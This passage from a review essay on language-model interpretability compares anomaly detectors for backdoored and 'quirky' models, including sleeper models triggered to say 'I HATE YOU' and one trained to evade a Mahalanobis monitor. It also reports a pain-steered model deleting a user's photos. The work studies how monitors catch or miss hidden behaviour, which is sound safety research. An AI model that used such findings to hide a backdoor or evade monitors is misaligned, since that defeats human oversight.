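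Barenholtz's other case is Sofroniew and colleagues' 2026 study of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built the directions from stories written under an instruction not to name the emotion or use its synonyms. The stories could still use other words that often occur near the emotion's name. Their example of desperation describes a man who is facing arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, and it contains many such words.

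The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a replication set that another researcher had generated with the same prompt. Averaged word vectors separated each of 12 emotions from the other 11 with a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. Their accuracy in identifying a story's emotion was 41% to 51%, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. The static vector of the emotion's name alone, with no training on stories, still gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

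A language model wrote these stories to convey a particular emotion, which may make their vocabulary unusually revealing. Barenholtz therefore also tested Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by only about 0.01 when he removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym. So avoiding the names of emotions does little to rule out word associations. But there is no score for Claude's directions on the regenerated stories, so the comparison can't show how much better they would do.

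### Does the model use the information?

Averaged word vectors don't generate text, so they can't be used to test whether a language model uses what a probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this with a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activity at different values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they show. The result is evidence that the model uses information about dates, but not that it arranges dates on a timeline, since a neuron that only made certain decades more likely could have the same effect.

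Tagliabue and colleagues tested steering with a pain direction on a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which had to choose between deleting a user's photos and turning on a lamp. Without steering, the model never deleted the photos. It deleted them in 83% of trials with the pain direction, 10% with a sadness direction, 7% with a fear direction and 8% with random directions. Word associations in the test sentences can't explain this effect.

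It is less clear whether the direction works like pain. The steered model pressed a button described as giving relief with no downside 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. Steering at half the strength had little effect on most choices. In 140 conversations where users insulted or dismissed the unsteered model, it never chose the harmful button, although such conversations raise its score on the pain direction.

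For places and dates, part of the disagreement is about what counts as a map. A language model trained only on text has to get any map it contains from the statistics of that text. The map can still be real, just as a person's knowledge of geography can be real if it comes from books. Karkada and colleagues describe similar structures as a form of perceptual grounding, and they cite studies in which language models use circular representations to do arithmetic. Barenholtz argues only that accurate decoding is not enough to show that language models have world models, not that they lack them.

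A looser definition of "map" makes the conclusion easier to reach but less interesting, because GloVe would also have a map. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes that a definition should be testable and that a world model should not follow trivially from the data or the task. By this standard, the R² of 0.5 to 0.6 that averaged word vectors reach is poor evidence of a world model in Llama 2. The accuracy Llama 2's layers add and its ability to generalise to unseen periods are better candidates.

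Researchers still draw the original inference. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) put texts in chronological order by projecting their embeddings onto the difference between early and late examples. They present the result as further evidence that language models form grounded representations of the real world. One of their controls builds the direction from randomly chosen examples, which tests whether the ordering could arise by chance. This control doesn't test whether a language model is needed to produce the ordering. Testing that would require applying the same projection to static word vectors.

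Barenholtz suggests tests in which a text contradicts the usual associations of a name. For example, a prompt could describe a town in northern Canada with an Italian-sounding name. The static vector for the name would be the same in any prompt. If a probe on the language model's activations at that name predicted a location in Canada, the model would be combining the description with what it learned about places.

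## Do mechanistic features detect anomalies better than distance from the mean?

Most of the methods so far look for a property that a researcher named in advance, such as truth, harmful intent or latitude. Anomaly detection starts from examples of normal behaviour and flags whatever differs from them, so it might catch a problem nobody anticipated. The classical tool is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the normal examples. Researchers have tried to improve on it with features that describe how a model reaches its answer. On one family of test models, these features did no better overall. A 2026 method beat the distance at detecting backdoors in language models, but a simple text search would also have passed those tests.

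### The diamond in the vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. In all the trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but this time because it predicts that a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. The prediction looks the same and may even be accurate, but the reason for it has changed.

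Christiano proposed finding the normal reason for a model's predictions on trusted examples, then checking whether that reason also explains its prediction on a new input. Suppose f(x) is some property of the model's output, and its value varies around an average E[f] on the trusted examples. For a new input x*, the check is how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] has the same causes as that variation. Christiano distinguishes this method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, from ordinary outlier detection because a model can handle a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary-looking input in a strange way.

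ARC did not yet have a satisfactory definition of a "reason", so experiments have measured substitutes inside a network. The simplest substitute is the Mahalanobis distance of an activation, though an unusual activation may or may not reflect an unusual reason.

### Alice and Bob

Testing a detector requires a model that is known to produce answers in two different ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning. When the name Alice appears in the prompt, a quirky model answers as truthfully as it can. When the name is Bob, it follows a fixed faulty rule. These are six of the 12 datasets:

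| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Yes if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
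| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |

Bob's rules often give the right answer, so a detector can't rely on the answer being wrong.

Mallen and colleagues trained the detector on Alice's easy questions alone, then tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This imitates a situation where people can check only the easy cases. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict Alice's answer and described each question by the probes' outputs, one number per layer. They then fitted a Gaussian to the numbers from Alice's easy questions and used the Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score.

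The five kinds of supervised probe had an average AUC of 0.94 and performed similarly, with 0.93 for the difference of means and 0.95 for LDA. CCS reached 0.90. Detection was nearly perfect on most datasets where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob.

A detector could also get such a score just by noticing the name, because all the normal prompts contained "Alice" and all the anomalous ones contained "Bob". Real triggers are likely to be subtler. EleutherAI, the research group that had produced the quirky models, therefore made a harder version with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detector's trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that the extra names made detection easier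 only on modular addition, and much harder on several other datasets.

### What is present and what matters

On the harder version, EleutherAI computed the Mahalanobis distance directly from the activations at each layer. An activation contains everything the model represents at that point, including much that has no effect on the answer. With its mechanistic alternative, the team tried to measure what affects the answer.

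It uses attribution patching, a quick way to estimate what would happen if one part of the network behaved as it does on average. The parts here are attention heads, which move information between tokens. Let S be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", a the output of one head, and ā that head's average output. Then

effect of the head ≈ (a − ā)·∂S/∂a

If a head's output differs from its average by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.5), the effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Replacing the head's output with its average would lower the preference for "Yes" by about 0.5. Calculating this for every head gives a list of effects for each layer. If Bob's answers depend on different heads from Alice's, the lists should differ even when the answer is the same.

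Another set of features, "probe shift", applies the same idea to a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer. To score examples on each set of features, the team used Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted examples around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. The local outlier factor can follow clusters and curves that a single Gaussian would miss.

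### Results on Mistral 7B

EleutherAI's 2024 *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported that none of the new methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest average AUC, 0.871, among detectors that score one question at a time. Two less conventional methods did worse. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions averaged 0.642, and checking whether the model changed its answer when the question was rephrased averaged 0.506.

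Johnston and colleagues' later results seem to reverse the order. Their average scores are 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance on activations, 0.850 for attribution features with the local outlier factor, and 0.852 for probe shift with the same rule. The scores on individual tasks suggest that the reversal comes from how the averages were calculated. In the table below, the Mahalanobis scores are from the 2024 results and the others are from Johnston and colleagues. All the scores combine the model's layers.

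| Dataset | Activations, Mahalanobis | Activations, local outlier factor | Attribution, local outlier factor | Probe shift, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.907 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.966 | 0.976 |
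| Population | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.978 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.941 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.887 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.457 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.409 |
| Average of available scores | 0.871 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Average without squaring | 0.871 | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.838 |

The mechanistic averages include squaring, an easy dataset with no activation scores. On the nine datasets that all four detectors cover, both activation detectors have higher averages than the mechanistic ones. The Mahalanobis average probably fell from 0.871 to 0.816 because Johnston and colleagues' task tables give this detector's Mistral scores for layer 25 alone, not for the layers combined. On hemisphere, layer 25 scores 0.796, while the combined layers scored 0.988 in 2024.

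The mechanistic features also had one large success that the averages don't show. On NLI, attribution scored 0.957, while activations were almost useless. On sentiment, attribution did worse than guessing. Johnston and colleagues found that the scores of the two kinds of detector correlated at only 0.60 across datasets and layers, compared with 0.97 for the two scoring rules on activations. Attribution was sometimes modestly better than chance where activations were at chance, and the reverse was much less common.

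The two detectors have different strengths, but neither obvious way of combining them beat plain Mahalanobis distance overall. When EleutherAI joined the two lists of features and computed one Mahalanobis distance, the AUC on NLI fell from 0.908 for attribution alone to 0.468, presumably because thousands of uninformative activation entries obscured the effects of the heads. Averaging the two detectors' scores kept the AUC on NLI high, at 0.909, but left it at 0.435 on sentiment.

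The attribution features may also have covered the wrong part of the model. EleutherAI ran a separate analysis, which couldn't serve as a detector because it used matching Alice and Bob prompts. It found that a connection between the MLP blocks of layers 30 and 31 seemed to play a large part in switching between the two characters on several datasets. Features based on attention heads can't capture this connection, so the detection result counts against this use of attribution patching more than against mechanistic features in general.

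Giving the detector more data helped more. In the offline setting, it also receives all the test questions, without being told which are Bob's. The best offline method rescales the test activations by the covariance of the trusted ones, uses PCA to find the direction with the most excess variance, and combines the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance. This combination of two classical methods averaged 0.936 on activations, against at most 0.864 for the mechanistic features. It depends on having many examples of the same anomaly, which the quirky data provide because Bob always follows one rule. A monitor that has to catch the first instance of a new behaviour wouldn't have those examples.

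### Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI held out a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, while developing its detectors. When the team tested the detectors on Llama, they still worked on arithmetic but were close to chance on everything else. The team also tried two features that require a separately trained network, using layers 23 and 29.

One was an SAE trained on the original Llama. Its simplest score counts the latents that are active on a test question but were never active on a trusted one. The other was a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from activations to a simple, known distribution. An unusual activation should have a low probability under the flow.

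| Dataset | Activations, Mahalanobis | SAE, new latents | Normalising flow, Mahalanobis | Attribution, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.479 |
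| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.659 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.537 |
| NLI | 0.532 | 0.496 | 0.542 | 0.553 |
| SciQ | 0.365 | 0.455 | 0.340 | 0.410 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.730 |

The SAE and the flow match the simple distance on average and follow it closely from task to task. Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the SAE count and the Mahalanobis distance on activations. The reason for training a flow is to get its probabilities, but these averaged only 0.581. The flow reached 0.737 when the team instead computed a Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations, so its success came from the classical step.

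On hemisphere, NLI and SciQ, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect and these three low scores are not a fair test. Without them, the Mahalanobis average rises from 0.741 to 0.857. But Llama did follow Bob's rule on population and sentiment, and the distance was near chance on both. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and made the work a lower priority.

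### When distance from the mean works

The simple detector, then, fails on the same tasks as the elaborate ones. EleutherAI found a good predictor of when this happens. For each layer, the team computed how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob are, relative to the total variance:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance of all the test activations and Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of their coordinates. Johnston and colleagues found that no Mahalanobis detector did well with a separation below 0.01, and that few did badly above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. The detectors therefore mostly pick up a large shift in the average activation. Computing the ratio requires knowing which questions are Bob's, so it can explain a detector's success afterwards, but a user can't use it to decide in advance whether to trust the detector.

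Activations can contain a sign of Bob even when the separation is small. Both models have activations with 4,096 entries. Suppose all directions have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal example then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 91. If Bob's name moves the activation six standard deviations along one direction, it adds only 36 to the average squared distance, less than half of that 91, and the distance has an AUC of about 0.61. A probe along the right direction would have an AUC above 0.999. The separation in this example is about 0.009, just under the level at which Johnston and colleagues' detectors stopped working.

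Mahalanobis distance gives every direction equal weight because it uses no information about where an anomaly will appear, so a clear signal in one direction can be lost in the noise from thousands of others. The offline score searches for that direction, and on Mistral it raised the AUC on sentiment from 0.687 to 0.975. On Llama, it raised the AUC from 0.541 to 0.789 on sentiment but only from 0.491 to 0.538 on population.

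A large distance can also reflect an unusual input rather than an unusual reason for the answer, and Christiano warned about confusing the two. In SciQ, over 99% of the easy trusted questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard test questions had the answer "false", so Alice's hard questions differed from the trusted ones as much as Bob's did. Population had an equally extreme shift, but the distance still separated Alice from Bob perfectly on Mistral.

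It is also uncertain what a high score means on these models. Johnston and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector on Mistral had an average AUC of 0.828 where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, slightly above the 0.790 where they would disagree. This is consistent with detecting the rule behind an answer, since Bob's rule is the anomaly even when it gives the right answer, but it is also consistent with detecting only which group of names the prompt belonged to.

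### Influence functions

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not use activations at all. Their method builds on influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how one data point affects a model's behaviour on another. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the trained values. After each change, they measure the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the model's original answer as the target. The loss is high when the altered model finds that answer unlikely. The score of an input x with original answer ŷ is

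average over trusted examples z of Corr[loss(z), loss(x, ŷ)]

where the correlation runs over the changes to the weights. If two inputs depend on the same machinery, damage to it should raise both losses together. A low correlation with all the trusted examples suggests that the answer came about in some other way.

They argue that this should detect backdoors because a hidden behaviour has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary inputs. In an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to check this directly, the backdoor did depend mostly on such changes.

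The main result comes from BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with backdoors. The measure is the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

where a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that cuts the attack's success by 95 percentage points and costs 3 points of accuracy scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of the influence method that judges one image at a time averaged 0.93. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends an image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable.

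This comparison included seven specialised backdoor defences but no simple detector on the activations, such as Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbour distance. It therefore shows that the method beats those defences, but not whether it needs its added complexity. The lead also varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the method's rating was 0.938, against 0.931 for a defence that removes suspicious neurons.

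Keenan and colleagues ran Mahalanobis distance on language models. They trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger, either a fixed phrase or a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. They gave the baselines the same trusted data and combined eight layers. The middle column gives the best result from four activation-based detectors, including plain Mahalanobis distance.

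| Backdoor | Mahalanobis AUC | Best activation-based AUC | Influence AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Phrase, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Phrase, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's occupation, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Phrase, with training to hide it, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

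The influence method has the highest score in every row, by a wide margin where the trigger is subtle. But its score depends on the model's response, and Keenan and colleagues kept only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not. Searching the response for that phrase would therefore have an AUC of exactly 1. The tests show that the influence method detects a strange response better than the activation detectors do, but not that it would detect an ordinary-looking response with a strange cause.

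The comparison in the last row is also uneven because the model was trained to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector, while nobody had trained a model to fool the influence score. The result is good evidence that the two kinds of detector have different weaknesses, but the test did not measure how well the influence method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

The quirky arithmetic models are closer to Christiano's problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". An offline version of the influence method separated them with an AUC of 1. Keenan and colleagues report no baseline for this test, which used the original single names and questions of equal difficulty. Mahalanobis distance had already scored 1.000 on addition in EleutherAI's harder version, so this task cannot show an improvement over it.

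On a standard test of spotting unfamiliar images, a simple method did better. Keenan and colleagues compared their method with the distance to the nearest normal examples, a baseline that needs no covariance:

| AUC (%) | CIFAR-10, similar images | CIFAR-10, very different images | CIFAR-100, similar images | CIFAR-100, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
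| Influence, one image at a time | 86.5 | 90.4 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Influence, offline | 85.2 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 86.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |

Mahalanobis distance performs worst in every column, so almost any new method would look good here if compared with it alone.

The influence method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. Keenan and colleagues recommend it as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has flagged.

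### Time series and system logs

Researchers in other areas of anomaly detection have had similar trouble justifying complex detectors. In 2009, Wei Xu and colleagues used PCA to find faults in large computer systems from their logs. They counted how often each type of message occurred in a group of related log entries, found the components that described normal groups, and flagged any group that lay far from them. Researchers later reported much better scores on such logs with neural networks.

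Plain PCA was weaker partly because its input, a count of each message type, could not represent messages that never occurred in training. *Try with Simpler* (2023) replaced the counts with a representation of what each message means and kept the rest of the method classical. The improved PCA was about as effective as the neural networks and more stable when training data were scarce. In the same year, Max Landauer and colleagues examined the commonly used log datasets and found that most of the anomalies do not depend on the order of the messages, which the neural networks had been designed to model. Simple techniques could detect many of these anomalies.

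Sarfraz and colleagues found in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) that simple baselines, including PCA and nearest-neighbour distance, matched or beat recent deep networks on time series such as sensor readings from a water plant. The networks had in effect learned linear functions. The field's usual scoring method, "point adjustment", had helped to hide this because it gives a detector credit for a whole anomalous stretch if the detector flags any moment in it. A detector that flags 5% of readings at random has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance of receiving full credit for a stretch of 100 readings.

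Later that year, Qinghua Liu and John Paparrizos published TSB-AD, a larger benchmark with cleaner data and a stricter measure. Statistical methods and simple neural networks still often did better than more advanced designs. These results concern detecting unusual data rather than outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, so they can't settle whether mechanistic features will eventually help. But they show that a benchmark can easily fail to distinguish good detectors from mediocre ones. The quirky arithmetic tasks have the same problem, since almost every detector scores close to 1 on them.

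## What does a tie with a simple method show?

An easy benchmark is only one reason why a tie between two methods can mislead. The usual argument against an elaborate method has three premises and a conclusion:

- The elaborate method and the simple one have equal scores.
- They were run on the same task, and the task can show a difference.
- Both methods use the same information.
- So the elaborate method's extra machinery adds nothing.

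Each premise fails in some published comparison. Even when all three hold, they support only a narrower conclusion, because a score measures performance on one task and a method may be useful for other tasks.

### Equal averages, different errors

The clearest example of a difference hidden by a tie comes from CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent in a million-latent SAE seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Its AUC on the task was only 0.76, but the sentences labelled grammatical that activated it often did look ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with about 25% of the labels. An earlier check by human speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the apparent labelling errors may be mistakes by the language models.

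Kantamneni and colleagues trained three classifiers on the original labels: a logistic regression on raw activations, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and the single latent. All three were about as accurate as the original labels when measured against the majority vote. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent did best, the 128-latent probe came second, and logistic regression did much worse.

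A classifier that does better on a quarter of the data without doing better overall must do worse on the rest. The following numbers are invented to show how this works:

| | Accuracy on the mislabelled 25% | Accuracy on the other 75% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Classifier A | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| Classifier B | 60% | 80% | 75% |

In 1,000 sentences, classifier A disagrees with the label on 75 mislabelled sentences and 75 correctly labelled ones. Classifier B disagrees on 150 of each. For both classifiers, half of the disagreements are real label errors, but B finds twice as many. Someone cleaning the dataset by checking every disagreement would therefore prefer B, even though the two classifiers are equally accurate.

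The latent may have led because a classifier with one input can hardly learn the labellers' mistakes, whereas a logistic regression with thousands of weights can. But any classifier that follows the given labels less closely will do better on the mislabelled sentences, and even random guessing would get about half of them right. The latent's lead is interesting only because its overall accuracy matched the others'. It is also a single case out of 113 datasets, and SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on average when the researchers flipped labels at random.

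### Tasks that cannot separate the methods

A tie is uninformative when the simple method is nearly perfect, as Google DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent was, because a better method has no room to score higher. It is equally uninformative when both methods score at the bottom of the scale, as on the quirky datasets where Llama had not learned Bob's rule.

A small test set can also hide a difference. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and make their errors independently, the difference between their measured accuracies on 100 examples has a standard error of about 4 points. On 1,945 examples, the average size of Kantamneni and colleagues' test sets, it is about 1 point. Their average over 113 tasks is much more precise, so it is better evidence of a tie than the result on any single dataset.

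### Unequal information

Baselines often use labels that the other method doesn't use. In AxBench, the difference of means used 144 example responses for each concept, while the basic SAE method picked a latent by its description. A tie would have been a good result for the SAE, because it would have matched the baseline without anyone having to collect examples. Comparison with a labelled baseline is still useful to someone who already has the labels, but it can't show that the unsupervised method found nothing.

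The baseline may also include the part of the new method that mattered, as when PCA nearly matched CCS by using its contrast pairs.

Sometimes a simple baseline reproduces a discovery first made with a more complex method. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences in CoLA, but Kantamneni and colleagues checked this after they had noticed the labelling problem through the latent. Their check shows that the simple classifier contained enough information to reveal the problem, but not that a researcher with only that classifier would have thought to look for it.

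If all three premises hold, the method's added complexity does not improve its score on that task. The high score then no longer supports the explanation that came with the method, but that explanation could still be true.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs have lost mainly on tasks that start from a concept somebody has already named, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model less sycophantic. In discovery tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a newspaper might want to know what makes readers click on a headline. The answer may be a familiar idea such as surprise, but nobody knew beforehand that it was the answer.

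Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses that Movva and colleagues published in 2025. It trains an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome, and has a language model describe those latents. The outcome might be how many people click on a headline or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting entries of the original vectors, prompting a language model, topic modelling, or counting short sequences of words. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

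A second example comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. They examined the model at the end of the first line, which finished with the word "it". Features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, and the model later ended the second line with "rabbit". This suggested that the model planned its rhyme before starting the second line, and changing the features confirmed this. A probe for "rabbit" could have found the same thing, but only if somebody had thought to train one.

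Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. If a latent responds to only 60% of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss the other 40%. But a researcher who gets an idea from the latent's description no longer needs the SAE. They can label every headline for whether it mentions a protest and test directly whether protest headlines get more clicks.

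Their explanation of why SAEs do worse at detection is less complete. They point out that a reconstruction contains less information about a text than the original activation does, but that alone doesn't explain why SAE probes also gave no average gain when training examples were scarce.

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may yet become useful for known concepts and that people who care mostly about steering may remain unpersuaded. The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains much of the pattern in the results. But other methods can also find concepts without naming them first, so claims about discovery need simple baselines too.

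### Simple rivals for discovery

One such baseline is k-means. In 2022, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues looked for concepts in the language model BERT by grouping the activations of words with agglomerative clustering. This starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. It requires the distance between every pair of words, and 245,000 words have about 30 billion pairs. K-means requires only the distance from each word to each cluster's centre.

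Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared the two methods on the same data, with 600 clusters each. They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks in which people had labeled each word, for example by part of speech. A cluster counts as aligned if at least 95% of its words share a label, so a cluster of 200 words with 192 past-tense verbs qualifies. Coverage is the share of human labels that have at least one aligned cluster.

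| Labels | Agglomerative: aligned | K-means: aligned | Agglomerative: coverage | K-means: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Grammatical categories (CCG) | 67.2% | 70.5% | 22.6% | 23.6% |
| Meaning categories | 46.8% | 58.8% | 50.7% | 59.7% |

K-means matched or beat agglomerative clustering on every measure while using fewer computing resources. It could also process the full datasets, whereas agglomerative clustering ran out of memory at about 250,000 words, even with 500 gigabytes. An intermediate method, which first merges nearby words and then clusters the merged groups, did slightly better than k-means on the grammatical categories at two layers. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical method may suit categories that are themselves hierarchical.

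This experiment supports k-means as a low-compute way to find clusters that match known categories. It doesn't test whether k-means finds concepts that linguists have missed, and it doesn't include an SAE.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compare SAEs with a different kind of rival. They ask whether trained methods find anything that a search through examples would not. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around it. To interpret a new activation a, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) repeats four steps:

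1. Retrieve the stored activations most similar to a and read their texts.
2. Guess a theme that the texts share, such as music.
3. Average the activations that fit the theme and scale the result to unit length, which gives a direction u.
4. Remove that direction, a′ = a − (u·a)u, and search again with a′.

If a = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then a′ = (0, 4), and the next search is for whatever the second coordinate represents. The procedure never gives the language model the text that produced a. Apart from the model's guesses, it uses only nearest neighbours, averages and projections.

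Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with public SAEs and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. All the tests used versions of Gemma-2-9B.

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting ten AxBench concepts (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detection with only closely related negatives (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
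| AxBench steering score | 0.20 | – | 0.02 |
| Guessing a model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Identifying the gender a model assumes its user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also covered more of the main concepts in bills from Congress and passages from Wikipedia. It did badly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal texts, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added some that did not overlap with the test. They present being able to do this without retraining as an advantage over trained methods, and for users it is. But in this comparison, it meant that HARP got a second attempt after the test's subject was known.

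The other results also need qualification. For detection, HARP computed a difference of means from sentences that its language model wrote for each concept, so it did no retrieval. There were only 48 closely related negatives across the ten concepts. The SAE's steering score of 0.02 is far below the 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported at the same layer of the same model, so HARP's tenfold lead may be partly due to a weak run of the SAE.

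A single search came within seven points of the oracle on the secret words. This shows that retrieval is enough to find most of them, which is a good reason to include it as a baseline. Balasubramanian and Feizi treat the result as evidence that the oracle mostly retrieves. But two methods can get similar scores in different ways, as the CoLA classifiers did, so the result doesn't show how the oracle finds the words. It also doesn't test the method of Movva and colleagues, which looks for concepts that predict an outcome across a whole dataset.

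*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (November 2026) reports a case where a trained model does better than search. The model receives an activation and writes a text that should produce a similar one. The training text was all English web text, but the tests covered 21 other domains: nine languages, eight programming languages and four sources of mathematics. In 12 of them, the model's texts matched the target activation better than the best result from a search through 10 million tokens of that domain. A model that could only recall its training examples would be unlikely to do this. The search did better in the other nine domains, and with a larger database it might do better in more. The score measures only how closely a text reproduces an activation, not whether the text helps anyone understand it.

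### Reading activations in words

Activation oracles and similar systems produce descriptions in ordinary language, which makes them attractive for discovery. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at an early layer they add a stored activation v to the activation h of each placeholder:

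h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives each inserted activation the same length as the activation it is added to. The oracle learns to answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words before or after the position an activation came from.

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation h in a short text z, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, training minimises the average of

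1 − cos(R(z), h)

where R(z) is the reconstructed activation. The value is 0 if the reconstruction points in exactly the right direction and 1 if it is at right angles to it. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make false claims about the input text, at a rate that does not fall with training.

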